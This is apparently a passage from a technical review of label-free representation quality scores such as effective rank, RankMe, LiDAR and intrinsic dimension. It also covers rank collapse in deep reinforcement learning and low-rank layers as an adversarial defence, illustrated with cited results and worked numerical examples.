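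One way to choose a setting such as the learning rate without labels is to keep the value that gives the highest effective rank, or the first to reach the maximum if several tie. In nine such searches, with probes on the embeddings, ImageNet accuracy was an average of 0.3 percentage points lower than when choosing by labels, and 1.3 points lower at worst. An older score, α-ReQ, fits a power law $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$ to the eigenvalues and ranks networks by how close $\alpha$ is to 1. In one of the searches, choosing by α-ReQ gave a network with 36.2% accuracy when one with 59.7% was available.

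### LiDAR and directions that carry only noise

A network can raise its rank without learning anything. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties reward high rank directly, and random outputs would satisfy them. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, therefore count only directions that help with the training task of recognising views of the same image. They treat each image as a class of its own and compute two covariance matrices, as in the measures of neural collapse. $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the images' average embeddings, and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the views around their image's average, plus a tiny constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank of

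$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}}=\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Suppose an embedding has two informative directions, in which image averages have variance 1 and views vary around them with variance 0.1. It also has two directions of pure noise, drawn afresh for every view with variance 1. The eigenvalues of the ordinary covariance are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, so the effective rank is almost 4. In the noise directions every image has the same average, so $\Sigma_b$ is zero there. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_{\text{lidar}}$ are 10, 10, 0 and 0, so LiDAR is 2. Thilak and colleagues prove more generally that adding independent noise units does not raise LiDAR when the constant is small enough.

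LiDAR still depends on the choice of views. It gives little weight to whatever the alterations change and full weight to whatever stays the same in every view, such as an unchanged background, regardless of what later tasks need.

Thilak and colleagues compared the scores with ImageNet probe accuracy for five self-supervised methods, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of network pairs that are ranked in the same order by both measures, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 0.58 means agreement on about 79% of pairs, and 0.82 on about 91%. The middle τ column is for RankMe computed on images altered in the same way as in training. I-JEPA and data2vec predict the representations of hidden parts of an image.

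| Method | τ, RankMe | τ, RankMe on altered images | τ, LiDAR | Best accuracy | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 70.6% | 56.8% | 67.9% |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 60.4% | 48.7% | 59.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 59.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% |

Between epochs 20 and 100, τ for VICReg fell from 0.45 to 0.21 with RankMe but rose from 0.53 to 0.81 with LiDAR. Part of LiDAR's advantage comes from the altered images, because selecting by RankMe gave the same I-JEPA network as selecting by LiDAR when RankMe was also computed on them.

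Even a metric that correlates highly with accuracy can lead to a poor choice of network. When Thilak and colleagues drew 20 sets of I-JEPA settings at random, RankMe on altered images had the highest τ, 0.90, but selecting by it gave a network with 53.4% accuracy, while the best had 69.0%. Selecting by LiDAR gave 61.2% or 66.9%, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders they measured. They also found that LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy, particularly for VICReg with high-dimensional embeddings. LiDAR values from different methods are hard to compare because each method samples its views differently.

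### Tests on published models

People choosing among published models usually have only the encoder, because developers discard the projector. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) therefore computed RankMe and several other scores, but not LiDAR, on the encoder outputs of 260 vision models, 209 of them trained with labels. Across all the models, RankMe's rank correlation with probe accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46 on six data sets.

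Within a single family of architectures, RankMe looked like a much better predictor, with significant positive correlations in 23 of 24 cases. But RankMe tends to grow with layer width, and dividing it by the width often removed or reversed the correlation. The table gives the results for CIFAR-100.

| Architecture | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.81 |
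| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.56 |

Wider models in a family are usually larger and more accurate, so RankMe may largely be measuring size here. For the 32 self-supervised models, its correlation was significant on only two of the six data sets. Those models were trained with several different methods, and Garrido and colleagues advise against comparing across methods, but a person choosing a published model has to make that comparison.

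Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor, and lower values went with higher accuracy. It estimates how many numbers describe a position on the possibly curved surface where the representations lie. If $\mu_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest, the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}$$

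If a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 50% further away than its nearest, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 2.5. If it is typically 10% further away, the estimate is about 10.5. A surface with a low intrinsic dimension can still span many directions. For example, the curve $(\cos t,\sin t,\cos2t,\sin2t,\dots,\cos5t,\sin5t)$ has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective rank of 10. The advice to seek high rank therefore does not strictly contradict the finding that low intrinsic dimension is better.

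Intrinsic dimension is not a universal predictor either. For ResNets, its correlation was significant on only two of the six data sets. Almpanakis and Kreshuk find the opposite relationship when training on medical images with very small batches, where their more accurate method has both a higher rank and a higher intrinsic dimension than its competitors. The competitors' representations were collapsing, so their low dimension probably reflected lost information.

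Effective rank can also fail to predict accuracy in small controlled experiments. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained one vision transformer with different losses and measured the rank of its 256-dimensional projector output. A contrastive loss alone gave a rank of 166.0 and an accuracy of 41.8%, while training only to predict hidden patches gave 15.9 and 42.1%. The network with the highest rank, 248.4, reached 51.1% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for a network with rank 109.8 and 49.2% for one with rank 9.4. They call effective rank "a collapse diagnostic, not a quality score". According to Manna and colleagues, Rudman and Eickhoff found in 2024 that a penalty that made language models' representations less evenly spread improved performance.

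### Discarded noise and discarded signal

Effective rank, like any score computed from activations alone, cannot show whether a network has kept the features it needs for its task. Suppose that a layer has two independent units, $a=\pm1$ and $b=\pm0.1$, and that training removes $b$. The effective rank falls from 1.06 to 1. The network can still classify every input if the label is the sign of $a$, but it can only guess if the label is the sign of $b$. The activations are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same.

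Language models trained to compress text seem to have lost useful information. In *Learning to Compress*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to turn a passage into eight vectors, from which a frozen copy of the model had to continue the text. They averaged the vectors into one 4,096-dimensional embedding. When the loss scored only the actual next words, the embeddings used roughly 10 dimensions and scored 46.2 on average across 14 tasks such as search and classification. When the loss instead made the frozen model's predictions match those it would make from the full passage, the embeddings used roughly 100 dimensions and scored 52.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that matching the full distribution of predictions preserves more information about rare words.

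The link is not tight. Scores under the first loss ranged from 42.95 to 51.85 across runs, so its best run nearly matched the second loss. Contrastive training afterwards increased the number of dimensions and raised the score to 58.5 and then 66.8, but it also used far more data, some of it labelled.

The first loss also made several of the eight vectors nearly identical. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one vector from each group of near-copies before averaging, the score of a model trained on 128,000 passages rose from 48.4 to 51.1. Near-copies can therefore harm an average by giving one piece of information too much weight.

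### Falling rank in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards. In deep Q-learning, a network $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its training target is

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1. The network thus learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of past play.

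Kumar and colleagues reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the effective rank of the last hidden layer falls during deep reinforcement learning, while the error in estimating the best achievable rewards rises. They define effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the total, so their figures are not comparable with effective ranks based on entropy. The collapse disappeared when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards that actually followed, but persisted when they reinitialised the network.

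One way to understand this is that each round of fitting slightly weakens the weaker directions, and the next round learns from the result. If each round keeps 99% of a strong direction and 80% of a weak one, 82% of the strong direction remains after 20 rounds but only 1% of the weak one.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether falling rank causes poor performance, a stronger claim than Kumar and colleagues had made. With one algorithm and a narrow range of settings on Atari video games, agents with higher rank scored better. With more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

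Several experiments changed rank and performance separately:

- **Activation function.** Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average. In two games, rank correlated strongly with score in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks.
- **An extra loss.** A strong contrastive loss kept the rank high but lowered the scores. Gulcehre and colleagues speculate that it stopped the network from ignoring irrelevant parts of the screen.
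- **Imitation.** Networks trained simply to copy the recorded play had a higher rank than Q-learning networks but scored lower.
- **A frozen player.** They froze a partly trained agent and let a copy of it go on learning from the frozen agent's play. When the copy learned from actual returns, its rank rose and its performance still dropped.

They also describe three phases of training that help explain the disagreement. The rank first drops within a few updates, often to a single digit, while the network learns simple behaviour, and this drop is harmless. It then rises as the network learns more complex play. In some runs it later collapses again, often along with performance. A network with a rank of 5 may therefore have barely started learning, or it may have lost its capacity to learn.

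In the late phase, rank collapses in ReLU networks mostly because of dead units, which output zero for every input. A layer of 512 units with 500 dead ones has a rank of at most 12. Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units. Rank could also collapse this way in imitation learning at high learning rates, so bootstrapping is not the only cause. Gulcehre and colleagues found that scores were poor only when the rank was severely low.

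The late collapse resembles lost plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new tasks. Joudaki and colleagues' later experiments on sequences of image tasks, described above, found duplicated units as well as dead ones. Both lower the rank and are hard to reverse, because a dead ReLU unit receives no gradient and exact copies remain identical. A network that has low rank because its current task is simple may still have live, distinct units that can learn the next task. The number of dead and duplicated units is therefore more informative about future learning than rank alone.

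### Low rank as a defence

Sanyal and colleagues (2018), cited by Gulcehre and colleagues, proposed that low-rank models can better withstand changes to their inputs, especially adversarial ones. This is plausible because a layer that passes on only $r$ of its $d$ directions removes any disturbance in the others. Random noise spread evenly over 512 directions shrinks to an eighth of its length when the layer keeps eight of them. But an attacker who knows which eight can confine the disturbance to them, so that the layer removes none of it. An attack designed against the network without the low-rank layer would not be confined in this way, so testing with it would make the defence look stronger than it is.

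Removing a direction can still help if the classifier relied on it unnecessarily. In the two-unit example, suppose the label is the sign of $a$ but the network has learned the score $a+5b$. At $a=1$, $b=-0.1$ the score is 0.5, and a change of length 0.098 to the two units flips the predicted label. With $b$ removed, flipping it takes a change of length 1. If the label is the sign of $b$, however, removing $b$ removes the information the classifier needs.

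Gulcehre and colleagues tested the related claim that robust agents need high rank. They randomly shifted or rescaled the screen in six Atari games and recorded the share of its normal score that each agent kept. Summed over increasing amounts of shift, this share averaged 2.04 for Q-learning agents and 1.26 for imitation agents. For rescaling, the averages were 1.60 and 0.87. The Q-learning agents had lower rank, so high rank isn't necessary for this kind of robustness. But the agents also differed in how they learned, and random shifts are much weaker than attacks.

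Results with real attacks give little support for low rank as a defence. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer became slightly easier to attack as its bottleneck narrowed, and Min and Vidal's more robust networks had higher stable rank. Networks that average their features are fragile even though they use only two directions. A low-rank layer also does not limit how much earlier layers amplify a perturbation along the directions it keeps.
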